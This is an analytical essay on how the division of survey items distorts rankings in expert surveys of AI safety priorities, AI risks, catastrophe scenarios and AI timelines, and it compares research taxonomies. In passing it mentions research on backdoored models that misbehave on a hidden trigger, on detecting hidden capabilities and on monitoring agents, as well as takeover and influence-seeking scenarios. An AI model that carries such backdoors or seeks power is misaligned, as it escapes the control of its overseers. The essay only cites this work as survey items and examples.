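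The survey's list kept some of Anwar and colleagues' divisions and changed others. It has seven items on in-context learning (a model's ability to learn from its prompt), the effects of scale, and reasoning, where Anwar and colleagues had 16 headings. The top-ranked item, "Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", combines three headings, on the limits of scaling, abilities that appear suddenly, and forecasting performance at particular tasks. The website of *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* lists nine research questions under those three. The fourth-ranked item, on monitoring AI agents, corresponds to one heading with two questions.

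By contrast, Anwar and colleagues gave research on interactions among many AI agents five headings, but the survey has six items on it. One item covers four of the headings, and another, on collusion between agents, covers the fifth. O'Brien and colleagues added four more items on security, network effects, communication between agents, and ways of measuring agents' behaviour. If the list had included only the first two multi-agent items, with their scores unchanged, they would have ranked 9th and 14th. With all six included, multi-agent research holds six of the top 18 places.

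Tests of dangerous capabilities in particular domains are mostly new to O'Brien and colleagues' list. Anwar and colleagues discuss hacking and biological and chemical weapons as kinds of misuse, but have no heading for tests of them. Three such tests rank 2nd, 3rd and 5th in the survey. Adding them was reasonable, since a list should include promising work that an older overview left out, but their ranks show how much the top of the ranking depends on decisions O'Brien and colleagues made before anyone took the survey.

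### Small panels, one for each category

The survey was open from 21 December 2024 to 4 March 2025. Each of the 20 categories had three to seven items and took about ten minutes to complete. Respondents could skip items, but mostly didn't. For example, seven people rated the importance of all seven hardware security items, and four rated all five robustness items. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about ten per person and 5.2 per item.

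The survey was therefore closer to 20 small surveys than to one large one, because a generous or harsh rater affects every item in a category. If one of the seven people who rated multi-agent research had been one step harsher on every item, two multi-agent items would have dropped from 7th and 8th place to about 12th and 14th. If the list had split the same six items among several categories with different raters, one person's habits would have affected fewer of them.

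The top of the ranking is especially sensitive to individual ratings. If one of the three people who rated the importance of "Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns" had given it 4 instead of 5, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.83 and its rank from first to third. The high score of the sixth-ranked item, on detecting hidden capabilities, is one of the best supported in the survey because 16 people rated it and agreed closely, with a variance of 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability.

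### The areas with no rank

O'Brien and colleagues excluded the 29 items that had two or fewer ratings on either question, so the published ranking covers 76 of the 105. Those 76 items received 505 importance ratings, which leaves roughly 40 assessments for the other 29.

Because people chose whole categories, five categories were excluded entirely: fairness (six items), ethics (five), privacy (five), accountability (four), and the safety of systems other than language models, such as robots (four). These account for 24 of the 29 exclusions. Four more were among the seven items on in-context learning, reasoning and scaling, a category that still included the overall winner. The last exclusion was a test of how well AI systems can do AI research.

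O'Brien and colleagues invited roughly equal numbers of specialists for each category. In February 2025 they contacted 45 more people in fields with few responses. They suggest that the many machine-learning academics in the sample may have favoured subjects popular in their field over privacy and fairness.

The way the list was divided may also have left some areas without scores. An expert interested in how AI affects society had to choose among fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the selection of values for AI, and each category took another ten minutes. If eight people split evenly across the first four, each category would get two ratings, below the threshold of three. If the organisers had offered the four as one category with a few broad items, all eight people would have rated the same items and those items would have had scores, though we can't tell whether the scores would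 have been high. A funder who looks for privacy research in the full ranking finds nothing, and could easily mistake its absence for a low priority.

The 16 areas that respondents suggested are also unranked. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their initial list didn't cover the whole field, and recommend letting respondents add areas in future surveys. They report the number of suggestions but don't list them, so readers can't check how many were new subjects and how many were parts of existing items. If all 16 were as promising as the 76 scored items, and enough people had rated them, one would expect them to take about 17% of the top ten places, or one or two. They might well be weaker, because the obvious areas were already on the list, or stronger, because respondents went to the trouble of naming them.

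### One entry per category

The simplest way to remove the effect of splitting is to give each category a single score, the average promise score of its items. Merging only the multi-agent category turns its six items (18.35, 18.29, 17.63, 17.00, 16.83 and 16.61) into one item that scores 17.45 and ranks 11th. Merging the three remaining tests of dangerous capabilities (20.22, 20.19 and 19.13) gives one item that scores 19.85 and ranks second.

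But merging only one category puts it at a disadvantage, because its average is then compared with the best individual items of categories that are still split. The table therefore merges all 15 categories that have scores. It also scores each merged category in two other ways, explained below. The numbers in brackets are ranks among the 15.

| Category | Items scored | Ratings per item | Average promise score | Best item's promise score | Highest importance × average tractability |
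|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities in specific domains | 3 of 4 | 3–4 | 19.85 (1) | 20.22 (2) | 20.32 (1) |
| Multi-agent interactions | 6 of 6 | 4–7 | 17.45 (2) | 18.35 (5) | 18.20 (3) |
| Science of AI evaluation | 5 of 5 | 14–16 | 16.53 (3) | 18.59 (4) | 17.66 (5) |
| AI agents and single-agent risks | 4 of 4 | 6–9 | 16.00 (4) | 19.70 (3) | 17.89 (4) |
| In-context learning, reasoning and scaling | 3 of 7 | 3–4 | 15.77 (5) | 21.25 (1) | 19.03 (2) |
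| Choosing values for AI | 5 of 5 | 4 | 15.76 (6) | 18.00 (7) | 17.33 (6) |
| Interpretability and transparency | 7 of 7 | 6–8 | 13.53 (7) | 17.50 (8) | 15.12 (8) |
| Robustness | 5 of 5 | 4 | 13.41 (8) | 17.00 (9) | 14.40 (10) |
| Hardware and infrastructure security | 7 of 7 | 6–7 | 13.41 (9) | 15.67 (10) | 15.44 (7) |
| Cybersecurity for AI models | 6 of 6 | 3–4 | 12.79 (10) | 18.06 (6) | 14.78 (9) |
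| Training and fine-tuning methods | 7 of 7 | 4–5 | 12.39 (11) | 15.20 (11) | 13.83 (11) |
| Scalable oversight | 5 of 5 | 8–10 | 11.84 (12) | 14.35 (12) | 13.38 (12) |
| Cooperative AI and mechanism design | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 10.75 (13) | 11.25 (14) | 11.47 (14) |
| Theory and provable safety | 6 of 6 | 10–12 | 10.69 (14) | 13.06 (13) | 11.89 (13) |
| General understanding of deep learning | 4 of 4 | 3 | 6.61 (15) | 8.89 (15) | 7.56 (15) |

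Tests of dangerous capabilities have the highest average score, followed by multi-agent research. The category that contains the top-ranked item is only fifth. Its other two scored items got 17.50, for work on how language models reason, and 8.56, for work on the theoretical limits of transformers, the design behind most language models. Its average also doesn't cover the four items that were excluded.

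One of the four tests of dangerous capabilities was also excluded. It would have needed a score below about 10.3 to pull the category's average under that of multi-agent research. Only 15 of the 76 scored items were that low, and the other three tests all scored above 19, so the category would probably still have ranked first with the fourth test included. A different panel would be more likely to change that, since only three or four people rated each test.

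Averaging importance and tractability before multiplying them, instead of averaging their products, can change the scores, but here the table stays almost the same. "Choosing values" moves ahead of "in-context learning, reasoning and scaling", and "hardware security" moves ahead of "robustness", but both pairs are nearly tied.

### From six places in the top ten to one or eight

O'Brien and colleagues highlight, in the survey and on its web page, that six of the ten most promising areas focus on evaluating dangerous capabilities. The six are evidently the three tests in specific domains and the areas on hidden capabilities, multi-agent metrics and evaluations, and measuring cyber threats.

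If these six were merged into one item, its average score would be 19.09 and it would rank third. The top ten would then contain one entry on evaluating dangerous capabilities, and the five freed places would go to other work, including research on how language models reason, checking interpretability methods, and controlling models that developers don't trust.

Splitting an item would also change the ranking. The item on weapons covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. If each had had its own entry and experts had rated all four as they rated the combined item, eight of the top ten entries would have been about evaluating dangerous capabilities. The same expert opinions could therefore give this topic one, six or eight places in the top ten, so the actual count of six mostly reflects how the list was divided.

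The high regard for evaluation, however, can be checked without counting places in the ranking. Twelve of the 76 scored items concern evaluating AI models, counting both evaluation categories and four items from other categories. A top ten drawn at random would contain one or two of them. All 12 rank in the top 25, and their average score is 17.54. Merged into one very broad item, they would rank sixth, behind several narrower items. Splitting a subject gives it more chances at a high place but doesn't raise its typical score, so it would be surprising if splitting alone had put all 12 in the top 25.

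The claim about multi-agent research is less accurate as stated. O'Brien and colleagues correctly say on the web page that all multi-agent areas ranked in the top 30, which is some evidence that the experts who rated them thought well of the whole subject. In the report, they add that only the tests in specific domains matched this. But all five items in the science of evaluation also ranked in the top 30, at 6th, 14th, 22nd, 24th and 25th, with 14 to 16 people rating each. The report also describes the top 30 as being out of 105, although only 76 items had a rank.

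A cut-off can also change which areas make the list, even without merging. O'Brien and colleagues say that their 15 most promising areas all average at least 4 on both questions, but the 11th and 12th have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. Applying the rule strictly still gives 15 areas, with those two replaced by the areas ranked 16th (communication between agents) and 19th (accommodating several value systems at once).

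The number of items each expert rated also affects another of the survey's conclusions. O'Brien and colleagues report that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more for both importance and tractability, and they see this as a strong sign for funders that useful work is available. Suppose a typical expert had a 30% chance of rating any given item that highly, and her ratings were independent. The chance that she rated at least one item that highly would be 51% after two items and 97% after ten, which is about the average number rated in this survey. Real ratings by the same person are related, so the effect would be smaller. Still, if respondents had rated whole categories, of which they chose about two each, fewer than 52 would probably have rated one as both important and tractable, even with the same views.

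### Whether a merged area deserves the average

Averaging assumes that experts would judge a merged area by its typical part. They might instead judge it by its most important part, since the survey's definition of importance implies that a whole area matters at least as much as any of its parts. For example, an expert might give "understanding scaling and reasoning" a 5 because it includes forecasting dangerous new abilities, and not lower the score because it also includes the theory of transformers.

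If each category gets the promise score of its best item, the category on in-context learning, reasoning and scaling moves from fifth to first, and tests of dangerous capabilities fall to second. Multi-agent research falls from second to fifth because its items are consistently good but none is outstanding. Cybersecurity for AI models rises from tenth to sixth because one item, on measuring cyber threats, scored more than three points above the rest of its category.

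Scoring a category by its best item brings back the advantage of splitting. As the calculation for separate ratings showed, the highest score among several items is usually partly due to luck, and the more items a category has, the larger that part is. The method also treats tractability the same way as importance, although $10 million may make a large difference to one part of a field and little difference to the field as a whole.

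The last column of the table shows a compromise that follows the definitions more closely. It multiplies the highest importance score in each category by the category's average tractability. I use the highest importance score because a category can't be less important than one of its parts. Tests of dangerous capabilities return to first place, followed by the category on in-context learning, reasoning and scaling, then multi-agent research. The average is only a guess at how tractable experts would consider a whole category. If they pictured $10 million spread over seven kinds of hardware security, they might well give a lower tractability score than they gave any single kind.

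All three methods put the same five categories at the top and the same five at the bottom, although the order within each group changes. Tests of dangerous capabilities always rank first or second. General research on deep learning always ranks last, but that result depends on three people, who rated all four of its items.

The low ranking of theoretical work on provable safety rests on more ratings, with 10 to 12 people rating each item, but they disagreed strongly. The highest-scoring item in the category, on AI designs whose safety can be verified, also had the highest variance in the whole survey, 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. Ratings typically fell about 1.7 points from the average on a five-point scale, so some experts must have rated it very high and others very low. Merging areas can't resolve this disagreement, and the average importance score of about 3.9 hides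 it whether the list has 105 items or 15.

O'Brien and colleagues had hoped for more than 53 respondents and ask readers to treat all the scores as directional, one piece of evidence among many. They also note that new challenges have emerged since the survey closed, including some related to models that reason at length before they answer. These caveats apply equally to the merged ranking, which uses the same answers. Merging reduces one distortion but does not fix the small panels, the missing categories or the self-selected sample.

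### What the finer list is good for

Merging also discards information that funders need, because they fund specific work rather than a whole category such as "cybersecurity for AI models". The items in that category average 12.79, but they range from 8.00, for protecting models against people who try to reconstruct them through queries, to 18.06, for measuring cyber threats. A funder who skipped the category because it came tenth would miss the item that ranked ninth on the full list.

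A more detailed list also shows why an area scored as it did. Access control and interface hardening scored 2 points higher for importance than for tractability, but the gap for its whole category is only about 1 point, with averages of 4.08 and 3.11. O'Brien and colleagues use such gaps to identify important work that needs more than $10 million or longer than two years, and they recommend coordinated programmes in supply-chain security and protected computing environments. A survey of 20 broad categories would have given them much less evidence for choosing these programmes.

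Comparisons within a category are also the fairest in the survey, because largely the same people rated all the items. When ten people rate both Debate and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and Debate scores higher by 14.35 to 8.68, the gap can't be due to one item having more generous raters. More generous raters could explain a gap between Debate and an item on multi-agent security, since few people may have rated both. The scores for individual areas are therefore most useful for deciding what to fund within a category, and a funder dividing money between categories has better reason to use the merged scores.

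Even 105 items may be too few for some readers. A new researcher looking for a project needs topics closer in scope to Anwar and colleagues' questions, such as how to test a system that monitors AI agents. But if the same 546 assessments had been spread over 200 questions, each question would have had fewer than three ratings on average, and most would have fallen below the survey's threshold for publication.

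## Signs of list effects in other surveys of AI experts

Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, the organisers of two other surveys asked AI experts to divide probability among listed options, so the answers could show a pull towards equal shares. Organisers of another group of surveys asked about nearly the same event under two names and got dates decades apart. None of the organisers set out to test how their list affected the answers, so the experts' real beliefs could also explain each pattern.

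### Five levels of harm

Saeri and colleagues ran their survey of 24 risks as a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing the panel's anonymous responses. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. In the later rounds, experts saw charts of earlier answers and other people's written reasons.

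For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Experts answered once for "business as usual", in which organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

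With five levels, an equal share is 20%. Under the formula for partition dependence, a pull of 0.25 toward that share turns a belief of 0% into a reported 5%, and a belief of 6.7% into a reported 10%. Ding and Feldman's experiments imply pulls between 0.04 and 0.47, so 0.25 is plausible but not established for this panel.

The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The last column shows what the experts would have believed if the pull had been 0.25.

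| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average reported chance of catastrophe | Belief implied by a pull of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 10.4% |

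The pull has little effect on the answers at the top of the table, which are already close to 20%. The experts also didn't simply spread their points evenly, since that would have given an average severity of 3.0.

Lower probabilities are more sensitive to this pull. Saeri and colleagues emphasise that experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks, even with pragmatic mitigations. With a pull of 0.25, experts would report 5% for a risk they thought had no chance of causing a catastrophe. Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations, at 11% or 12%, but the same pull would put the underlying beliefs at about 8% or 9%. The scale could therefore have partly produced these findings, but we can't tell from the averages whether it did.

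### Flat answers or real fears

Some individual answers are evidence against a strong pull toward an even split. One expert put 70% on substantial harm from discrimination and 30% on severe harm, which left nothing for catastrophe. Another put negligible and minor harm from disinformation at 0.1%. A pull of 0.25 would have given every level at least 5%. But Saeri and colleagues chose which comments to publish partly for their clarity and concreteness, so these answers may come from unusually careful respondents.

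An average can also combine very different answers. If one expert in four put 20% on every level and the other three put nothing on catastrophe, the panel's average for catastrophe would be 5%. The project's data are public, so a researcher could look for experts who gave every level the same probability.

The experts may also have meant what they reported. Some of these risks could plausibly cause $100 billion in losses worldwide over five years. The team first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. One respondent estimated that scams cost around $10 billion a year in Australia alone.

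The choice of experts could also raise the estimates. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but at least one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths, so the gap between those estimates and the survey's is weak evidence about the effect of the scale.

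Several features of the study probably weakened any pull. Six experts tried the questionnaire while thinking aloud, and the team revised the thresholds in response. Each level came with descriptions of harm in ten areas, such as deaths, financial loss and damage to democratic norms. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, although these averaged about eight of the 24. The later rounds let experts reconsider, but the form already contained their previous answers, so changing a flat answer took effort.

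Saeri and colleagues don't report trying a scale with a different number of levels, though they considered adding a sixth. Raising the threshold for catastrophe had left a gap between severe harm, which stopped at $10 billion, and catastrophic harm, which started at $100 billion. They decided against a sixth level because it would have made the task harder without much gain in precision. It would also have lowered an equal share from 20% to 16.7%, so a pull of 0.25 toward an equal share would have turned a belief of zero into 4.2% instead of 5%. A risk that only just passed 5% might then have fallen below it. The team warns that small changes in the descriptions of the levels could move a risk across the 10% line.

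The project's website gives readers less warning. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* opens its findings with the 18 risks that had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and says that most established risk management frameworks would call this "intolerable". MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a page of charts, describes its figures as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". That description implies that about a fifth of the experts expected a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, but the figure is the average probability they gave. A reader who thinks each expert chose one level has no reason to suspect that the probabilities drifted towards equal shares.

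### Risks that overlap or don't fit

"Dangerous capabilities" and "Weapons and cyberattacks" overlap, and both are among the five most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues put a harm under weapons if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could also come from an accident or from an AI system pursuing the wrong goals. But an expert who fears AI-assisted bioweapons has good reason to raise both scores, so this one fear can account for two of the top five places. If the list had combined the two risks, another would have entered the top five.

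The team gives conflicting accounts of whether the taxonomy's groups overlap. In a note in the main paper, the team says the taxonomy's creators put each documented risk in its most relevant group but did not treat the groups as mutually exclusive. In the supplement, the team says it chose the taxonomy partly because its groups were designed not to overlap, so that experts would rate clearly distinct risks.

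Overlap has a different effect on the question about experts' top three concerns. Disinformation received 22.1% and loss of consensus reality, meaning a breakdown in people's agreement on basic facts, received 21.6%. If the list had combined these two entries, which are both about AI damaging public knowledge, and nobody's other choices had changed, the combined entry would have received between 22.1% and 43.7%. It would have overtaken weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, unless more than 78% of the people who chose loss of consensus reality had also chosen disinformation. But a combined entry for weapons and dangerous capabilities would have received between 26.8% and 48.4%, so the published percentages can't show which subject worries experts most.

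One risk, "AI welfare", didn't fit the scale. It covers the treatment of AI systems that might have feelings, but none of the ten areas of harm included harm to AI systems. Experts were told to adapt the area on human and civil rights, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts and warn that its low ratings don't show that experts consider it unimportant.

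The experts still count AI welfare among the 24 risks with a chance of catastrophe above 5%. This is perhaps the best sign of a scale effect in the study, because people who can't tell how a scale applies have little to go on except the scale itself. Another possible explanation is that the 48 experts who said they knew about AI welfare take the subject seriously and really think a catastrophe is possible.

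### Six ways to a catastrophe

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) shows how average answers can look like an equal split across the options even when most individual answers don't. The survey was sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. It asked them to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause.

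The list had five named scenarios and a catch-all:

- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence cause a catastrophic failure.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humanity gradually loses influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans.
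- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.
- Other scenarios.

With six options, an equal share is 16.7%. The average answer was between 15% and 18% for each of the five named scenarios and 25% for the catch-all. The medians were between 10% and 12.5% for the named scenarios and 20% for the catch-all.

The respondents also seemed to know so little that they might be tempted to give each option an equal share. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers selected at random, to 6, for the certainty one has about a fair die.

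But at most three respondents could have divided their probability equally among the six scenarios, since equal shares would give each scenario 16.7% and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The figures also limit how strong a partial pull toward equal shares could be. With six options, someone with a pull of 0.3 gives at least 5% even to a scenario she thinks impossible. Since 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, their pull can't have been much above 0.3, if the formula describes them at all.

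Disagreement among respondents explains the even averages better than agreement does. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and answers for the hostile AI system typically lay 13 points from the average. That distance would have been zero if everyone had agreed, and about 28 points if the panel had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario. The list may have helped make the averages even, because the organisers chose the scenarios most prominent in earlier discussions. A scenario usually becomes prominent because some researchers believe in it, so each of those researchers would find one to support on the list.

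A modest pull toward equal shares could still have affected the total for a whole type of scenario. Three of the six entries describe AI systems with the wrong goals, so an equal spread would give them a combined 50%, which is exactly the median respondent's total. If the list had combined the three into one of four entries, an equal share would have been 25%, and a respondent who believed the total should be 50% but had a pull of 0.3 would have reported 42.5%. Clarke and colleagues interpret the 50% as a sign that concern about such systems was still common but far from the only one, and that interpretation would also fit 42.5%.

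In the fault-tree experiments, people assigned too little probability to the catch-all category, but in this survey "other scenarios" had the highest median. Researchers who spend their careers thinking about unfamiliar dangers may find it easier to remember that a list is incomplete. Some described the scenarios they had in mind in comments, and most of these had not been made public. Even so, 20% may be too low for an entry that covers every unnamed possibility, and there is no way to check.

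Nearly 70% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the hostile AI system scenario since entering the field. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Support theory would predict this drop as rival scenarios gained names and descriptions. Hearing good new arguments would also lower the probability, as would concluding that some other catastrophe would probably happen first.

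The organisers asked people not to estimate scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour, which should have removed some of the least informed answers. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* describes about ten "walkthroughs" used to improve the questions before the launch. But in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a co-author says the scenarios may not have been mutually exclusive and advises readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

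One reader went further, matching each scenario to a field of research and calculating that work on cooperation would be only half as important as work on the hardest problems of alignment. One of the authors replied that respondents had been very uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped and that fields of research don't correspond neatly to scenarios. The format is another reason for caution. If a pull of 0.3 gives every entry at least 5%, the survey can hardly show that one scenario is a hundred times less likely than another, even if everyone on the panel thinks so.

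### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts, a research group, asks machine-learning researchers in two ways when AI will reach human-level performance. One version uses the term "high-level machine intelligence", which means that AI can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other uses "full automation of labor", which means that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

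Researchers consistently expect the automation of all occupations to come decades after the automation of all tasks. The two should arrive at about the same time, because an occupation consists of tasks. The table gives the year by which researchers thought each had a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey year | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years | How many times as far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
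| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The latest survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports its results and the earlier dates for all tasks. The dates for all occupations in 2022 and 2023 come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The 2016 date comes from a less authoritative source, the prediction market question *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*.

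The gap between researchers' forecasts for machines that can do every task and for the automation of all occupations has nearly halved since 2022, but in each of the last three surveys they thought the second was about four times as far away as the first. A difference this steady is unlikely to be chance, especially in surveys this large. The latest used answers from 1,580 people, although they were only a small fraction of those invited and probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

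AI Impacts put each question to a different part of the sample, so the gap doesn't show that individual researchers contradicted themselves. This design makes the comparison similar to a split-ballot experiment, except that the two questions differ in their definitions as well as their names. According to Portfolio, the latest survey's report says that the reason for the gap is unclear and that definitions and wording may account for part of it.

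*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* offers a more specific explanation, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Companies would have to buy the machines, and customers and regulators would have to accept them. This would justify a long delay, but the question's definition requires only that someone could build the machines. Deployment can therefore explain the gap only if many researchers used their own definition of automation, as householders in the 1966 census did when counting rooms.

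The two names may also bring different examples to mind. A machine-learning researcher who reads "every task" may think of the tasks she tests models on, such as answering questions or writing code. When she reads "any occupation", she may think of nurses, plumbers and judges, and of everything a machine would have to master to replace them. This would resemble the experiment in which people thought death from disease less likely after reading about atypical diseases. The earlier date could then be the mistaken one, because the word "task" made her forget the hardest tasks.

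Partition dependence is a poor explanation for this gap. AI Impacts uses two versions of its timing questions. One gives a probability and asks for the year, and the other gives a year and asks for the probability. If the second version offers dates 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, it divides the future into four periods, and someone who spreads her probability equally over them will report a 50% chance within 20 years, whatever the event. If the questions about both events offered the same dates, this would pull the answers closer together, so the real difference in opinion might be larger than the published one.

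The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's pairs and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. The choice of curve probably matters most for dates far in the future, where the answers leave more for it to fill in. It could therefore change the size of the gap, and would probably move the 2098 date more than the 2042 one.

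Rewording a question doesn't always change the answer. The latest survey also used three versions of a question about the probability that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Answers to one general version averaged 18.3%, and the average over all three was 18.2%, so the other two probably gave similar results.

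## How surveys and research agendas divide AI safety

Survey organisers often take their items from research agendas and overviews, which divide the field for other purposes. An agenda sets out the work its authors think a field needs, and its headings help readers navigate it. It can have seven headings on one subject and one on another without misleading anybody. If a survey organiser copies those headings and asks experts to score them, the imbalance affects the result.

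### Four ways to sort the same research

Taxonomies of AI safety research usually group work by the stage of a system's life at which it applies, the type of risk it addresses, the technique it uses, or the institution that has to act.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts technical research by stage into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The second area follows the traditional steps of safety engineering, which are specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it does so. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed a draft of the document at a conference in Singapore in April 2025.

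*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, divides AI safety by type of risk. The types are misuse by people, misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's wishes), honest mistakes, and structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact and none of them is clearly at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

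Funders often sort by technique, because they want researchers to recognise their own work. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) sorted the 21 research areas in its 2025 call for technical safety proposals into five groups. The Alignment Project, a funding programme from the UK AI Security Institute, goes further and sorts alignment research into about ten fields and methods, including cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. This makes sense for a fund that hopes to attract people who have never worked on AI.

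Schuett and colleagues (2023) focused their survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, on companies trying to build human-level AI. They asked 51 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what these companies should do, such as hiring a chief risk officer or commissioning outside audits.

Many lists mix these principles. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* summarises the 2026 agenda in which Gekker and colleagues ranked 68 projects. The agenda has four themes: strategy and policy, coordination between government and industry, security engineering, and the governance of AI agents that face attackers. The first two themes concern institutions, the third concerns a technical skill, and the fourth concerns a type of system. A standard for checking the identity of AI agents could reasonably go under any of the last three.

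The 20 categories in O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 survey also mix different kinds of things. "Scalable oversight" is a family of techniques, "Multi-agent interactions" concerns a type of system, "Privacy" is something to protect, and "Hardware and infrastructure security" covers the equipment AI runs on. As a result, one piece of work can belong in several categories. In a 2024 paper, for example, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when they saw a hidden trigger. O'Brien and colleagues cite the paper as an example for three items, each in a different category, on modifying a model's behaviour, defending against planted triggers, and studying misalignment in simplified models. An expert who admires it could rate all three items higher as a result.

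Earlier lists were much shorter. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, listed five problems, grouped by whether the system has the wrong goal, it is impractical to check its work often enough, or it does damage while it is learning. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, had four broad headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Neither had a main heading for interpretability.

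The table compares the newer taxonomies, starting with Anwar and colleagues' overview, the main source of O'Brien and colleagues' list.

| Taxonomy | Main principle | Size | Scope | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | Source of the difficulty: weak scientific understanding, weak methods, or society | 3 groups, 18 challenges, over 200 questions | Language models, including governance | Suggest research projects |
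| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | Mixed | 20 categories, 105 items | Technical work on or around the model | Rank areas for funders |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | Institution | 50 practices | Conduct of leading AI companies | Measure agreement |
| AI security agenda, 2026 | Mixed | 4 themes, 68 projects | Protection of AI systems from theft and attack | Rank projects, separately for importance and cost-effectiveness |
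| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Stage | 3 areas, 13 sections | Technical work on general-purpose AI | Find common ground among countries and companies |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Stage, plus society's resilience | 4 areas, 13 sections | Same, with a companion report on managing AI agents | Same |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Technique | 5 groups, 21 areas | Technical safety research | Invite grant proposals |
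| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Type of risk | 4 risks, 2 covered in depth | Severe harm from very capable AI | Describe the company's approach |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Academic field | About 10 fields | Alignment and control | Invite grant proposals |

Entries vary in size as well as number. In the AI security agenda, Irregular notes that the most important projects tend to need large-scale action by governments or institutions, or deep technical research, and are often among the hardest to carry out. The most cost-effective ones are shared tools, such as assessment protocols. The agenda's rankings by importance and by cost-effectiveness therefore partly reflect project size. A large project can do more good but takes more effort, so it tends to rank higher on importance and lower on cost-effectiveness. Publishing both rankings lets readers see this, which a single combined score would hide.

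The sorting principle also determines which items appear beside each other. Confidential computing techniques, for example, keep data and AI models secret even from the owner of the computer that processes them. O'Brien and colleagues list them under hardware security, beside tamper-proof casings. The newer Singapore document lists them under the control of deployed systems, as one of several hardware tools that could let companies and governments prove they are keeping an agreement. Experts who rate items relative to those around them may think of theft when they read the first list and international treaties when they read the second.

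### What changed in Singapore between 2025 and 2026

The two Singapore documents share much of their text and many of their contributors, but their taxonomies differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, updates the 2025 edition after a second conference in May. It gives societal resilience its own area, explaining that growing numbers of incidents had shown that trying to prevent harm is not enough. This area covers ways to prepare for, respond to and recover from AI failures and misuse.

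| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and benchmarks | Own section | Merged into "System Evaluations" |
| Dangerous capabilities | Own section | Merged into "System Evaluations" |
| Metrology (the science of measurement) | Own section | No section |
| Monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem | Section under control | Section under societal resilience |
| Societal resilience | One section under control | A fourth area with three sections |
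| Infrastructure and institutions for AI agents | No section | New section under societal resilience |
| Specifying what a system should do | Seven topics in two groups | Three topics |

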